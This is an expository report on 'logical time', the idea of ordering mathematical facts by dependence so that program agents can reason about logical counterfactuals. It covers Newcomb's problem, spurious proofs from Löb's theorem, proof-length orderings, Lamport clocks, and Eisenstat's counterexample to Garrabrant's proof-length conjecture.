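# Logical time: ordering mathematical facts to find what depends on what

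## Why a direction between logical facts is wanted

Logical time is an informal ordering of mathematical facts in which later facts depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. The idea comes from a small circle of researchers on the theory of rational agents, many of them at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. The facts being ordered, called logical facts, are those that mathematics alone determines, such as the value of 7 × 8, the millionth digit of π, or the output of a given program on a given input. They do not happen at any moment, and nobody can change them. Still, it is natural to say that a program's output depends on the outputs of its subroutines, and odd to say the reverse. Logical time is an attempt to use that asymmetry in decision-making, where an agent has to consider what would follow if it acted differently than it does.

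### The agent as a program

That question becomes awkward once the agent is itself a piece of mathematics. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. The agent is a program that returns a number representing an action. The world is a larger program that calls the agent and returns another number, the payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs, so it lacks only the results of computations it has not yet carried out. In a later post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev writes U() for the world (the "universe") and A() for the agent.

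Neither program takes any input, so the code completely determines the output, as Nesov (2010) stressed in *Controlling Constant Programs*. A() is in this respect like 7 × 8. If A() returns 1, then "A() = 1" is a truth of arithmetic, and "A() = 2" is false in the same way as "7 × 8 = 57". An agent that wonders what would happen if it returned 2 is supposing that falsehood. In this report, a logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if a logical fact were different. Philosophers also call this a "counterpossible".

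Some logical counterfactuals seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the conjecture that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think the conjecture is false. If it were true, the encryption that protects the Internet would fail. That claim about encryption seems to make sense even if somebody proves that P and NP differ. Nobody has a general rule for telling sensible logical counterfactuals from silly ones.

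*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on a theory that treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function, disputes that the agent must suppose something impossible. It proposes the supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option," which is contingent because such agents could exist. But to suppose this, the agent has to set aside its knowledge of which program it is. That knowledge is part of the set-up in Slepnev's model, and anyone who drops it must still say which other programs to imagine in A()'s place and how the rest of the world would respond to each.

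### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor concluded that the agent will take only the second box, and is empty if it concluded that the agent will take both. The predictor is very accurate and has already filled the boxes. Let A() = 1 mean that the agent takes only the second box and A() = 2 that it takes both.

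| | Second box full | Second box empty |
|---|---|---|
| A() = 1 (second box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A() = 2 (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory, the academic standard, tells an agent to weigh only what its act causes, and the act does not affect what is already in the box. Let p be the probability that the second box is full. Taking it alone is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for any p. But in Slepnev's version the predictor works by calling A(). The same program determines both the contents of the box and the choice, so two of the four cells in the table cannot occur. The agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes only the second box and $1,000 if it takes both.

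Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, make the same point with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, causal reasoning assigns cooperation a value of 2p and defection a value of 2p + 1, so it recommends defection. Yet the two programs must act alike, and each would do better if both cooperated. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists defend defection even here. People who accept that answer have much less need of an ordering of logical facts than those who think the agent should treat the prediction as a consequence of its output.

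When U() calls A() twice by name, it is easy to see how U() depends on A(). It is harder in Nesov's variant, where the predictor is a separate program, P(), which computes the same output as A() but need not resemble it in any other way. An agent that looks for its own name in the world's code will find the place where it acts but miss the place where P() predicts it. Nesov concluded that the agent should work out the dependence from the definitions of the two programs, instead of being given it in the problem statement. Predictions can also be imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, and programmers who foresee its choice with 90% accuracy.

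So the agent has to sort logical facts. When it supposes that A() returns 2, some facts, such as P()'s output and the contents of the second box, should change along with A(). Others, such as the $1,000 in the first box, the code of U() and the multiplication table, should stay the same.

### What material implication leaves out

Logic already has an "if … then", so that is the obvious thing to try. The material conditional φ → ψ is false only when φ is true and ψ is false. Slepnev's agent uses such conditionals to choose an action. It searches for proofs, up to a set length, of statements of the form "A() = a → U() = u", then performs the action for which it found the largest u. An agent that chooses in this way is called a proof-based agent. In Newcomb's problem it easily proves that A() = 1 → U() = 1,000,000 and that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, without examining its own code, so it takes only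 the second box.

The result is right, but the conditionals behind it are a poor substitute for statements about what would happen. A conditional with a false antecedent is true whatever its consequent. Given that A() in fact returns 1, it is true that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000, and equally true that A() = 2 → U() = 1,000,000,000. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed how this could lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose U() returns 1,000 if A() = 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent relies on a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. The function gives 99% to "A() = 1 → U() = 1" and 99% to "A() = 2 → U() = 5". The agent chooses 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it would have got by choosing 1. Yet both statements the function rated as likely are true, the first only because A() did not return 1.

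Slepnev's agent avoids this trap because it chooses the action with the largest payoff it can prove. If it could prove two different payoffs for the same action, it could prove that the action leads to a contradiction, and therefore prove any payoff for it, however large. It would then take that action, and the proof system would have proved something false. If the system is sound, each action therefore appears to the agent to have one consistent set of consequences, even though all but one of the actions are impossible.

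This protection does not cover reasoning about anyone else. Soares and Fallenstein use a procedure of this kind to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, in a world that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. It is easy to prove that the program does not return Med, so "if it returns Med, the payoff is 3" is also provable, and the procedure may recommend Med. Slepnev limited his claim to an agent's counterfactuals about itself.

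Material implication has a second defect that matters more here, which is that it has no direction. The statement φ → ψ is equivalent to its contrapositive, ¬ψ → ¬φ. "If A() = 1, the second box is full" is therefore the same claim as "if the second box is not full, A() ≠ 1", and a reader could take the second form to mean that the box governs the agent. In Newcomb's problem the conditional also holds both ways, because A() returns 1 exactly when P() does. Requiring the implication to be provable doesn't help. If φ and ψ are both provable, then so are φ → ψ and ψ → φ, so any two theorems provably imply each other, even if they are unrelated.

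### Provability, and two theorems about it

The usual proof system in this work is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. Its axioms specify how these behave and include induction, the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A statement φ is provable in PA, written PA ⊢ φ, if some proof ends with φ. PA is consistent if no proof ends with a contradiction (written ⊥), such as 0 = 1.

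Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a statement of arithmetic can express that φ has a proof in PA. □φ is shorthand for that statement, and the consistency of PA becomes the arithmetical statement ¬□⊥.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that PA, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency:

If PA ⊬ ⊥, then PA ⊬ ¬□⊥.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the short argument. Gödel's first theorem supplies a sentence G that is equivalent in PA to "G is not provable", and shows that a consistent PA does not prove G. PA can carry out that reasoning, so it proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G and therefore G, which the first theorem rules out.

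Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, concerns statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ is true". One might expect PA to prove all of them. In fact it proves such a statement only where it already proves φ itself:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

PA also proves the theorem's internal form, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* explains that Gödel's result is the special case of the theorem where φ is ⊥. The premise □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove ⊥.

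Both theorems bear on an agent that reasons about itself. Gödel's explains why Slepnev's agent, after finding its two proofs about the boxes, cannot use its own decision to prove arbitrary claims about action 2. To do so, it would first have to prove that no proof gives action 2 a better payoff. It could then infer that it will return 1, so "A() = 2" is false and implies anything. But as a commenter on the post observed, only the consistency of PA guarantees that no such proof exists, and PA does not prove its own consistency.

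Löb's theorem is less kind. In the note that MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced, Patrick LaVictoire writes that it illustrates the self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show the damage in the five-and-ten problem. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and U() simply returns whatever A() returns. The agent searches for a proof that taking the 5 pays more than taking the 10. If it finds one it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Now let σ be the statement

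(A() = 5 → U() = 5) and (A() = 10 → U() = 0).

Suppose σ is provable. An agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5 bill. The first half of σ is then true because U() returns 5, and the second half is true because its antecedent is false. So if σ is provable, σ is true. PA can verify this argument, so it proves □σ → σ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves σ, and the agent takes the $5 bill.

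Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid mathematics, but "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is a bad guide to action because the agent would receive whatever it picked. More thinking does not fix the mistake, because the agent makes the conclusion true by relying on the proof. A different decision rule can help, as with Slepnev's agent, which chooses the action with the largest sum it can prove and would take the 10 here. Even so, the example shows that a conditional can be true and provable but still be the wrong thing to act on.

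### The hope for a logical "before" and "after"

Physical causation has a direction. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together, and one can infer either from the other, yet nobody expects to prevent the storm by pushing the needle up. Judea Pearl's calculus of causal graphs makes this precise through interventions, which set a variable to a chosen value from outside, cut its dependence on its own causes, and let everything else follow. Knowing the order of events in time helps greatly in drawing such a graph. Since no effect precedes its cause, time order rules out half of the candidate arrows, though it doesn't show which of the rest are real. It also allows one to hold the past fixed when supposing a different action today.

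In Newcomb's problem, ordering events by time gives the wrong answer, at least for those who would take one box, because the predictor filled the boxes before the agent chose. They want an order in which A()'s output comes first, and the prediction and the physical act both come after it. Soares and Fallenstein draw this as a graph for the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs, with one node for the shared algorithm and an arrow from it to each player's action. They could not say how to construct such a graph in general, or how a change at one node should spread to algorithms that correlate with the agent's but don't refer to it. They wanted an account of "how 'changing' one logical fact can 'affect' another". If logical facts came in an order, taken for instance from what is computed or proved from what, an agent could hold the earlier facts fixed and let only later ones vary. The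 conditional from the five-and-ten problem might then turn out to go against that order.

Abram Demski traces the name "logical time" for such an order to a conference call with Daniel Demski and a few others, but does not remember who said it first (*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, 2018). Scott Garrabrant had already used the idea in a post. For Garrabrant, a fact is in an agent's past if it feeds into the agent's computation, in its future if the computation feeds into it, and in neither if there is no such connection.

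A commenter on Demski's post who had taken part in the early discussions recalled the example that prompted the phrase. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert promises to pay for a lift once he reaches town, and the driver, an expert reader of faces, sees that he is lying. The hitchhiker wants a second chance, but repeating the promise is useless because he is the same person who lied a moment ago. He has to show that he has taken in what happens to people who lie to this driver, and that he is now later than they are in a sense that clocks don't measure. Demski's own first example is a chess player who imagines moving a bishop, follows the imagined game to a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The real game is logically later than the imagined one because it depends on how the imagined one came out.

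When another commenter proposed "functional time" instead, Demski kept "logical time" because he liked its paradox, that "logical truth is timeless, but any logical system must have a proof ordering". He offered the phrase as an aid to intuition, asked readers not to take it too seriously, and said he was not interested in seeing anyone define it formally, apart from formal work on logical causality itself. On his account, a picture of logical time is only a picture of logical counterfactuals, and the notion "adds nothing, formally". An order of logical facts therefore has to be justified by the counterfactuals that a particular construction yields.

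## Ordering logical facts by computation, derivation and proof length

Researchers have tried ordering logical facts in three ways: by which program calls which, by when a theorem prover reaches each fact, and by how long the proofs are. The three orderings can differ even in a small example.

A program f, given the input 3, runs for a million steps and returns a = f(3) = 17. A second program calls f(3), multiplies the result by 0 and returns b = 0 · a = 0. A third, unrelated program h, given the input 5, runs for a thousand steps and returns c = h(5) = 9. Suppose that the only way to find a or c is to follow the program's steps one by one. Suppose also that every loop in f has a preset limit, so it is easy to prove that f(3) returns some number, but not easy to prove which number.

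### Which program calls which

In the order of computation, x comes before y if evaluating y involves calling x, either directly or through other programs. So a comes before b, and c is not ordered relative to either. This is a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. It contains no loops as long as the programs halt, because if evaluating x required the value of y and vice versa, neither evaluation would finish.

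Anyone who can read the code can work out this order. It handles the simplest version of Newcomb's problem well, where the world U() calls the agent A(), so A()'s output comes before the contents of the box. An agent that supposes a different output can let the box's contents change and hold fixed whatever A() calls. The order fails in Nesov's variant, because the predictor P() and the agent A() don't call each other, so neither comes before the other. An agent that followed the order would hold the prediction fixed and take both boxes.

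The order also depends on how somebody happened to write the program. The call to f(3) makes no difference to b, because 0 times any number is 0. A compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, might therefore delete the call. The program would return the same output, but a would no longer come before b.

Scott Garrabrant bases his picture of logical time more on influence than on calls. He imagines the world as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show which facts directly influence others. The agent is one of the nodes. Paths of arrows lead to it from its past and from it to its future. He calls all other facts "space-like separated" from the agent.

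Garrabrant borrowed the phrase "space-like separated" from special relativity. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect only the places and times that a flash of light from it could reach. Thomas explains in *Violating causality* that two events are space-like separated if neither lies within reach of the other's flash, and nobody can say which of them happened first. In Garrabrant's logical version, someone working out the value of everything in the world could evaluate the facts that are space-like separated from the agent either before or after the agent, because neither result would alter the other.

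Garrabrant treats what an agent observes as its past and what it controls as its future. An agent might not want some of this control. For example, its own beliefs determine whether the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" is true. An agent can also observe only part of a fact. If it reads only the last digit of a, which is 7, Garrabrant would like to put that digit in the agent's past and treat the rest of the number as space-like separated. He was not sure that one can always divide facts this way. Here a single run of f produces both digits, and it is hard to see what would make one earlier than the other.

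Garrabrant drew the division to make a point about probability. An agent already knows its past and needs no probabilities for it. The standard arguments for Bayesian probability, in which an agent revises its degrees of belief by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, assume that the agent's beliefs don't affect the facts. That is true of space-like separated facts but not of facts in the agent's future. Garrabrant suggested that this might be why logical inductors don't seem entirely Bayesian. A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including some about its own probabilities, and improves them as it computes for longer.

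Garrabrant's picture treats a and b differently than the order of computation does. He is willing to count a fact as space-like separated from an agent if it seems to lie in the agent's past but has no effect on the agent's algorithm or observations. The number a has no effect on b, so the two would be space-like separated despite the call.

To apply this test, one has to know what b would be if a were different. That is easy here, because replacing the call to f(3) with a variable x gives 0 · x, which is 0 whatever x is. It is harder for a program that calls f(3) and returns 1 if the result is above 1,000 and 0 otherwise, when f never returns more than 1,000 on any input. In that case, a influences the program if one may imagine f(3) returning 2,000, but not if one may imagine only outputs that f could produce on some input. Deciding which outputs one may imagine is a question about logical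 counterfactuals, the kind of question the order was supposed to help answer.

### When a theorem prover reaches a statement

The derivation order is based on proofs rather than on the code's calls. Demski offers it as a toy model of logical time. A theorem prover lists all the theorems in some order, and a theorem's time is its first position in the list. If the list is φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, the time of a theorem φ is the smallest n for which φₙ is φ. This ranks any two theorems, even unrelated ones. A statement that the prover's axioms neither prove nor refute has no time.

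This order need not follow dependence. Each line of a proof comes after the lines it uses, but most theorems have many proofs, which can use different facts. One proof of b = 0 traces all million steps of f(3), arrives at a = 17, and then works out that 0 · 17 = 0. Another, in which the number 17 does not appear, shows that f(3) returns some number and applies the general law that 0 · x = 0.

A prover that mostly runs programs will therefore list a = 17 before b = 0, while one that tries general laws first will list b = 0 long before a = 17. Both provers are sound and eventually list the same theorems. Any two theorems provably imply each other, so the direction of dependence comes only from the record of a particular search, not from which theorem is provable from which.

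One simple kind of prover works in rounds. It starts with the axioms, and in each round it adds every sentence that follows from the ones it already has by a single application of the inference rules. A theorem's time is the round in which it first appears.

Counting rounds measures how deep a proof is, which can be very different from how long it is. The prover can establish each of the million steps of f(3) separately, all within the same few rounds. It can then join neighbouring steps into two-step stretches, those into four-step stretches, and so on. Twenty doublings are enough, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. By this measure a = 17 comes quite early, even though the same proof written out in full has at least a million lines.

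### Proof length as a clock

A forum post, apparently by Jack Gallagher, proposes using proof length as logical time. It treats a proof of length k as "a logical observation at time k", so a theorem's time is the number of symbols in its shortest proof.

Ordering by proof length puts b = 0 first in the example, because its proof needs only the general law and the short argument that f(3) returns a number. The proof of c = 9 has to follow a thousand steps, and the proof of a = 17 has to follow a million, so c comes second and a last. This reverses the order in which a and b are computed. It also places c before a, although neither has any bearing on the other.

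| Order | a = 17 and b = 0 | a = 17 and c = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | a first | no order |
| Derivation | depends on the prover | depends on the prover |
| Proof length | b first | c first |

Gallagher wanted such a clock to break cycles. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* considers a case where ψ would be true if φ were, and φ would be true if ψ were, but the two suppositions lead to different imagined worlds. It shows that no causal graph without loops can generate counterfactuals that contain even one such cycle. These cycles cannot occur if every statement has a number and influence runs only from smaller numbers to larger ones. Gallagher thought proof length was the most natural source of such numbers, and perhaps the only one.

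The choice has some intuition behind it. Sam Eisenstat, though pessimistic about the whole direction, saw an affinity between a fact being easy, being temporally "early", and depending on few facts while many depend on it. For example, the basic laws of arithmetic have short proofs, and almost everything else uses them.

An agent that supposes something false also needs a way to stop the contradiction from spreading. If it adds a = 18 to the axioms, ordinary logic will sooner or later yield a = 17 as well, and from a contradiction it yields every sentence whatsoever. Gallagher's remedy was to "censor" contradictions. In the notation above, the censored version of D is

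D′(S) = {φ : φ ∈ D(S) and ¬φ ∉ S}.

In words, a sentence that follows in one step gets in only if its negation is not already there.

We can extend the example with a fourth program, which calls f(3) and returns d = a + 1 = 18. If we suppose that a = 18, the consequences d = 19 and a ≠ 17 follow almost at once. When the long trace of f(3) reaches a = 17, the rule discards it because a ≠ 17 is already in the set. b is still 0 and c is still 9. Most people would want this result, where only d changes along with a.

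The answer is much worse if the agent supposes that d = 19. The fourth program's code gives d = a + 1, so a = 18 follows by subtraction within a few steps, and the true value of a again arrives too late. The fourth program calls f, so a is in its past by the order of computation, and a = 17 also has a slightly shorter proof than d = 18. The supposition has therefore changed a fact that comes earlier in both orderings. Adding d = 19 only at the time when d = 18 would have appeared would avoid this, because a = 17 would already be in the set and the rule would discard a = 18. The counterfactual therefore depends on when the supposition is added as well as on the rule.

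Another weakness of censoring is that it catches only direct contradictions. Suppose S contains φ, φ → ψ and ¬ψ. The rule blocks ψ, but ¬ψ also yields ψ → χ for any sentence χ. Chaining this with φ → ψ gives φ → χ, and φ then gives χ. So any sentence whose negation is not yet in S can still enter. The formula does not cover ties either. If φ and ¬φ both follow in the same round and neither is already in S, both enter. Anyone using this rule with the ordinary laws of logic would have to restrict those laws too.

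Eisenstat discussed the proposal with Gallagher and agreed that it made intuitive sense for the case they had in mind. He thought it was hard to find a general definition that matches intuition, and hard even to have an intuition about the general case.

### Lamport's clocks

Computer scientists have used the term "logical time" for much longer, in a sense useful for comparison. In 1978 Leslie Lamport published a way of ordering events in a distributed system, a group of programs that run separately, often without a shared clock, and communicate by sending messages. Mattern's *Logical Time* gives the definition of Lamport's relation, "happened before". One event happened before another if it came immediately before it in the same process (a single running program), if it was the sending of a message and the other was the receipt of that message, or if a chain of such links leads from the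 first to the second. If neither event happened before the other, they are causally independent.

Lamport modelled this relation on special relativity, with messages in place of flashes of light. He told Thomas that he got the idea while reading a 1975 paper on keeping one database on several computers. The paper's design could carry out two operations in the opposite order to the one the messages implied, which Lamport recognised as a violation of causality.

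His clocks are simple counters. Each process adds 1 to its counter at every event and attaches the current count to any message it sends. On receiving a message, a process compares its own count with the one attached, takes the larger, and adds 1. Write C(e) for the count at event e. The counters then satisfy what Mattern calls the clock condition:

if e happened before e′, then C(e) < C(e′).

An event with a lower count did not necessarily happen before one with a higher count. Suppose one process finishes computing a as its first event and sends the result as its second. Another process receives the message, which sets its counter to 3, and finishes computing b at 4. A third process, which exchanges no messages with the others, finishes computing c as its sixth event. The counts are 1 for a, 4 for b and 6 for c. They put a and b in the right order because a message connects them. They also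 put c after both, although the 6 reflects only the number of events in the third process.

Raynal and Singhal (1996), in *Logical Time*, call clocks consistent if they meet the clock condition, and strongly consistent if an event with a smaller timestamp than another is also guaranteed to have happened before it. Lamport's counters are consistent but not strongly consistent, because a single number doesn't record which process an event depended on.

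Later researchers restored that information with vector clocks, which keep a separate count for each process. In the example, a gets (1, 0, 0), b gets (2, 2, 0) and c gets (0, 0, 6). One event happened before another exactly when no entry in its vector is larger than the matching entry in the other's and at least one is smaller. So a happened before b, while c is incomparable with both. The drawback is that, in general, the vectors need as many entries as there are processes.

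Proof length does worse than Lamport's counters, because it isn't even consistent. If dependence means that one program calls another, then b depends on a but has the shorter proof. Since b is 0 in any case, it arguably doesn't really depend on a, but the same problem arises with a program whose result does vary with a. One such program calls f(3) and returns the remainder when a is divided by 2. If the last step of f doubles a whole number and adds 1, there is a short proof that a is odd, and so that the remainder is 1. Finding that a is 17 still takes a million steps, so proof length puts the remainder well before a.

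Even a consistent clock would be of limited help. If e's count is at least as large as that of e′, then e did not happen before e′, but a smaller count doesn't show that e happened before e′. This was enough for Lamport, because he already knew which messages the processes had sent and wanted numbers that agreed with them. People who order logical facts by proof length, by contrast, start with the numbers and want to find out what depends on what.

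### How much of the order is arbitrary

Eisenstat thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Proof length gives an answer for any given proof system, but that answer may depend on details such as the system's notation for numerals. It is hard to believe that an agent's choices should depend on such details.

Daniel Satanove raised a similar objection to Gallagher's proposal. He suggested that the definition would probably work just as well if it were changed only by delaying every proof of a statement of the form x + y = z by one step. He added that any strictly increasing function of proof length should also work.

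The second suggestion is less damaging than the first. Doubling every length, for example, changes the numbers but not their order. Delaying the sums does change the order. If a sum and a product both have proofs of length 40, they were simultaneous before the delay, and now the product comes first. A sum at 40 used to precede a product at 41 and is now simultaneous with it. The delayed clock still breaks cycles as well as the original does, because any assignment of numbers breaks cycles if influence runs only from smaller numbers to larger ones. Gallagher's aim of breaking cycles therefore gives no reason to prefer proof length to the alternatives. Satanove concluded that the clock should describe how an agent learns theorems, and pointed out that proof length suits only agents that search through proofs in order of length, with no sense of where to look.

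Computer scientists make arbitrary choices of this kind too. Raynal and Singhal explain that when a system needs to rank two events with the same count, it usually ranks them by the identifying numbers of their processes. This is harmless because the events are independent and the processes only need to use the same ranking, for instance to settle whose request to serve first. The ranking matters more for an agent, which would use it to decide which facts change with its choice.

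The choice of proof system can also reverse the order of two facts, even between systems that prove exactly the same theorems. Add a = 17 to PA as an extra axiom. It was already a theorem, so nothing new becomes provable. But a = 17 now has a proof one line long, and it comes before b = 0 instead of long after it. (Adding axioms that PA does not prove can shorten proofs as well, which matters when a predictor uses a stronger logic than the agent.)

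That example is contrived, since the answer is written into the axioms, but large differences also arise between standard systems. Some proof systems include a rule called cut, which allows a proof to establish a lemma and then use it. From "Γ proves φ" and "Γ together with φ proves ψ", where Γ is a set of assumptions, the rule gives "Γ proves ψ". In pure predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some" without any axioms about numbers, Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every theorem also has a proof without cut, though it may be vastly longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov separately found families of theorems that have fairly short proofs with cut, but whose shortest proofs without it grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. A theorem from one of these families can come early in the ordering with cut and extremely late without it, while theorems that gain little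 from lemmas hardly move.

Some differences in length are more robust. Proofs can be translated between the usual textbook systems that allow lemmas with at most a polynomial increase in length, meaning an increase bounded by some fixed power of the original length. The short proof of b = 0 and the million-step proof of a = 17 would probably keep their order under any such translation, but the two multiplications might well change places. There is therefore good reason to rely only on very large differences when basing counterfactuals on proof length. The proof-length conjecture of 2015 does this, although it compares the proofs of two conditionals with the same antecedent instead of the proofs of two separate facts.

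## The conjecture that short proofs give correct counterfactuals, and its refutation

Scott Garrabrant proposed the proof-length conjecture at a MIRI workshop on decision theory held on 4–6 May 2015. According to the conjecture, for any statements φ and ψ, if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would be true if φ were. Most people at the workshop thought this could not be right, but they repeatedly tried and failed to find a good counterexample, and started calling the idea "the trolljecture".

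The idea is that a false statement implies everything, but some of its implications take much longer to prove than others. In the earlier example, f(3) returns a = 17 after a million steps, and another program returns d = a + 1. The conditional a = 18 → d = 19 has a proof of a line or two. a = 18 → d ≠ 19 is also a theorem, but only because a is not 18, and proving that takes a million steps unless there is a shortcut for ruling out 18. The conjecture therefore selects d = 19, as most people would.

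The conjecture also handles the five-and-ten problem. U() returns whatever A() returns, so "A() = 10 → U() = 10" has a very short proof, while the proof of the spurious "A() = 10 → U() = 0" is longer because it has to use Löb's theorem. An agent that compared the lengths of the two proofs would have no reason to believe the spurious implication.

### What Garrabrant left informal

Garrabrant left three terms in the conjecture undefined and saw no way to define them without spoiling it.

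Garrabrant had no definition of "legitimate counterfactual consequence" and thought that finding one would solve many open problems in decision theory, so he conveyed the idea with examples. One of them uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. A fast method for 3SAT would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check, so if computers could solve 3SAT quickly, P would equal NP. Garrabrant counted this as a legitimate counterfactual whether or not P = NP, and "if computers could solve 3SAT quickly, P would differ from NP" as an illegitimate one. The proof lengths seem to fit his judgment. The first conditional is a textbook theorem. The second can be true only if there is no fast method for 3SAT, so proving it would settle the P versus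 NP question.

His other example was Newcomb's problem, where "the box is empty" is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of "I take both boxes", even for someone who in fact takes one. In Slepnev's version, the code of U() gives a short proof that if A() = 2 then the box is empty. If the agent actually takes one box, one can also prove that if A() = 2 then the box is full, but only by proving that A() does not return 2. Causal decision theorists would reject this example, so not everybody shares the intuition that Garrabrant wanted to capture.

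He left "much shorter" vague because any precise threshold seemed arbitrary, and suggested reading it as "half as long" until somebody found a counterexample. If he had claimed only that some computable function gives a large enough gap, no single pair of statements could have refuted the conjecture, because its defenders could always have chosen a function that demands a larger gap.

Garrabrant deliberately did not say which proof system to use for measuring "the length of the shortest proof". He did not want a case to count against the conjecture if PA does not prove φ → ¬ψ but a stronger system proves it in a few lines, and those lines are why we don't believe that ψ would follow from φ.

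The conjecture also gives only a sufficient condition for a counterfactual to be correct, so it doesn't define counterfactuals. It gives no answer when the two proofs have similar lengths. For example, if we suppose that 7 × 8 = 57, we can derive a contradiction within a few lines, and any ψ and its negation then each follow in one more step.

### Eisenstat's counterexample

Sam Eisenstat soon found a counterexample and posted it in a comment on the conjecture. He then worked out a simpler version in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The payoffs resemble those of the five-and-ten problem, except that one of them depends on whether PA is consistent:

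- U() = 10 if A() = 1 and PA is consistent.
- U() = 0 if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent.
- U() = 5 if A() = 2.

The agent looks for one proof. It returns 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", and otherwise it returns 2. It has no need to search further, because action 2 plainly pays 5. (No ordinary program can search through infinitely many proofs or check that PA is consistent. One has to imagine that both programs can consult an oracle, or treat them as definitions in arithmetic.)

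Almost everyone who works with PA believes that it is consistent, so action 1 ought to be worth 10. Yet PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0. The proof is by contradiction. Working in PA, assume that A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0. Then:

1. PA is consistent, because otherwise action 1 would pay 0.
2. PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", because the agent returns 1 only if such a proof exists.
3. PA proves "A() = 1". Whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. Here that is enough, with the agent's code, to prove that the agent returns 1.
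4. PA does not prove "A() = 1 → U() = 0". If it did, it would prove that U() is both 10 and 0, and it would be inconsistent.
5. PA therefore does not refute the assumption, since refuting "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0" is the same as proving "A() = 1 → U() = 0".

Let T be PA with the assumption added as an axiom. If PA does not refute the assumption, then T is consistent. The argument used only PA and the assumption, so T proves its own consistency. Gödel's second theorem applies to T as well as to PA, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption, so PA ⊢ A() = 1 → U() = 0.

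The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. If it returned 1, PA would prove that it takes action 1 and that action 1 yields both 10 and 0.

The conjecture applies only if the opposite conditional, A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0, is much harder to prove, and PA does not prove it at all. Eisenstat shows this with a model of PA, a structure in which all of PA's axioms, and therefore all of its theorems, are true. Since PA does not prove its own consistency, it has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. These models contain extra objects besides the ordinary numbers, and one of these extra objects counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. In such a model PA "proves" everything, including the conditional that the agent is looking for, so A() = 1 and U() = 0. The opposite conditional is false in that model, so it is not a theorem of PA.

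The conjecture thus implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. The conjecture implies the latter because PA proves A() = 1 → □⊥ and does not prove A() = 1 → ¬□⊥. Eisenstat found both conclusions intuitively wrong. He allowed that someone might give some probability to a payoff of 0 and some to 10, but he argued that it would be surprising if the correct account of counterfactuals gave 0, the less intuitive payoff, with certainty.

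### The version with a bounded search

One could object that a conditional with no proof has no shortest proof, so there is nothing to compare. Eisenstat answered this objection by letting the agent search only through proofs up to some length n.

The argument that action 1 yields 0 still works, and its length is O(log n), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to log n. It can be this short because it only has to include the bound n, which takes about log n digits to write, without carrying out the search.

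PA now proves the opposite conditional too, but only with a long proof. If there were a proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 10" within the agent's limit, the agent would find it and return 1, and PA would be inconsistent for the same reason as before. So there is no such proof, and the agent returns 2. PA can prove this by running the agent, which means checking that no proof up to length n proves the conditional. Since PA then proves that A() is not 1, it can prove that A() = 1 implies anything, including U() = 10. A proof of A() = 1 → U() ≠ 0 can't be much shorter than n either, because the payoff after action 1 is either 0 or 10, so a few more lines would turn it into a proof of A() = 1 → U() = 10.

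One conditional therefore has a proof of length roughly log n, while every proof of the other has length roughly n or more. A large enough n makes this gap wider than Garrabrant's "half", or any other fixed ratio, requires.

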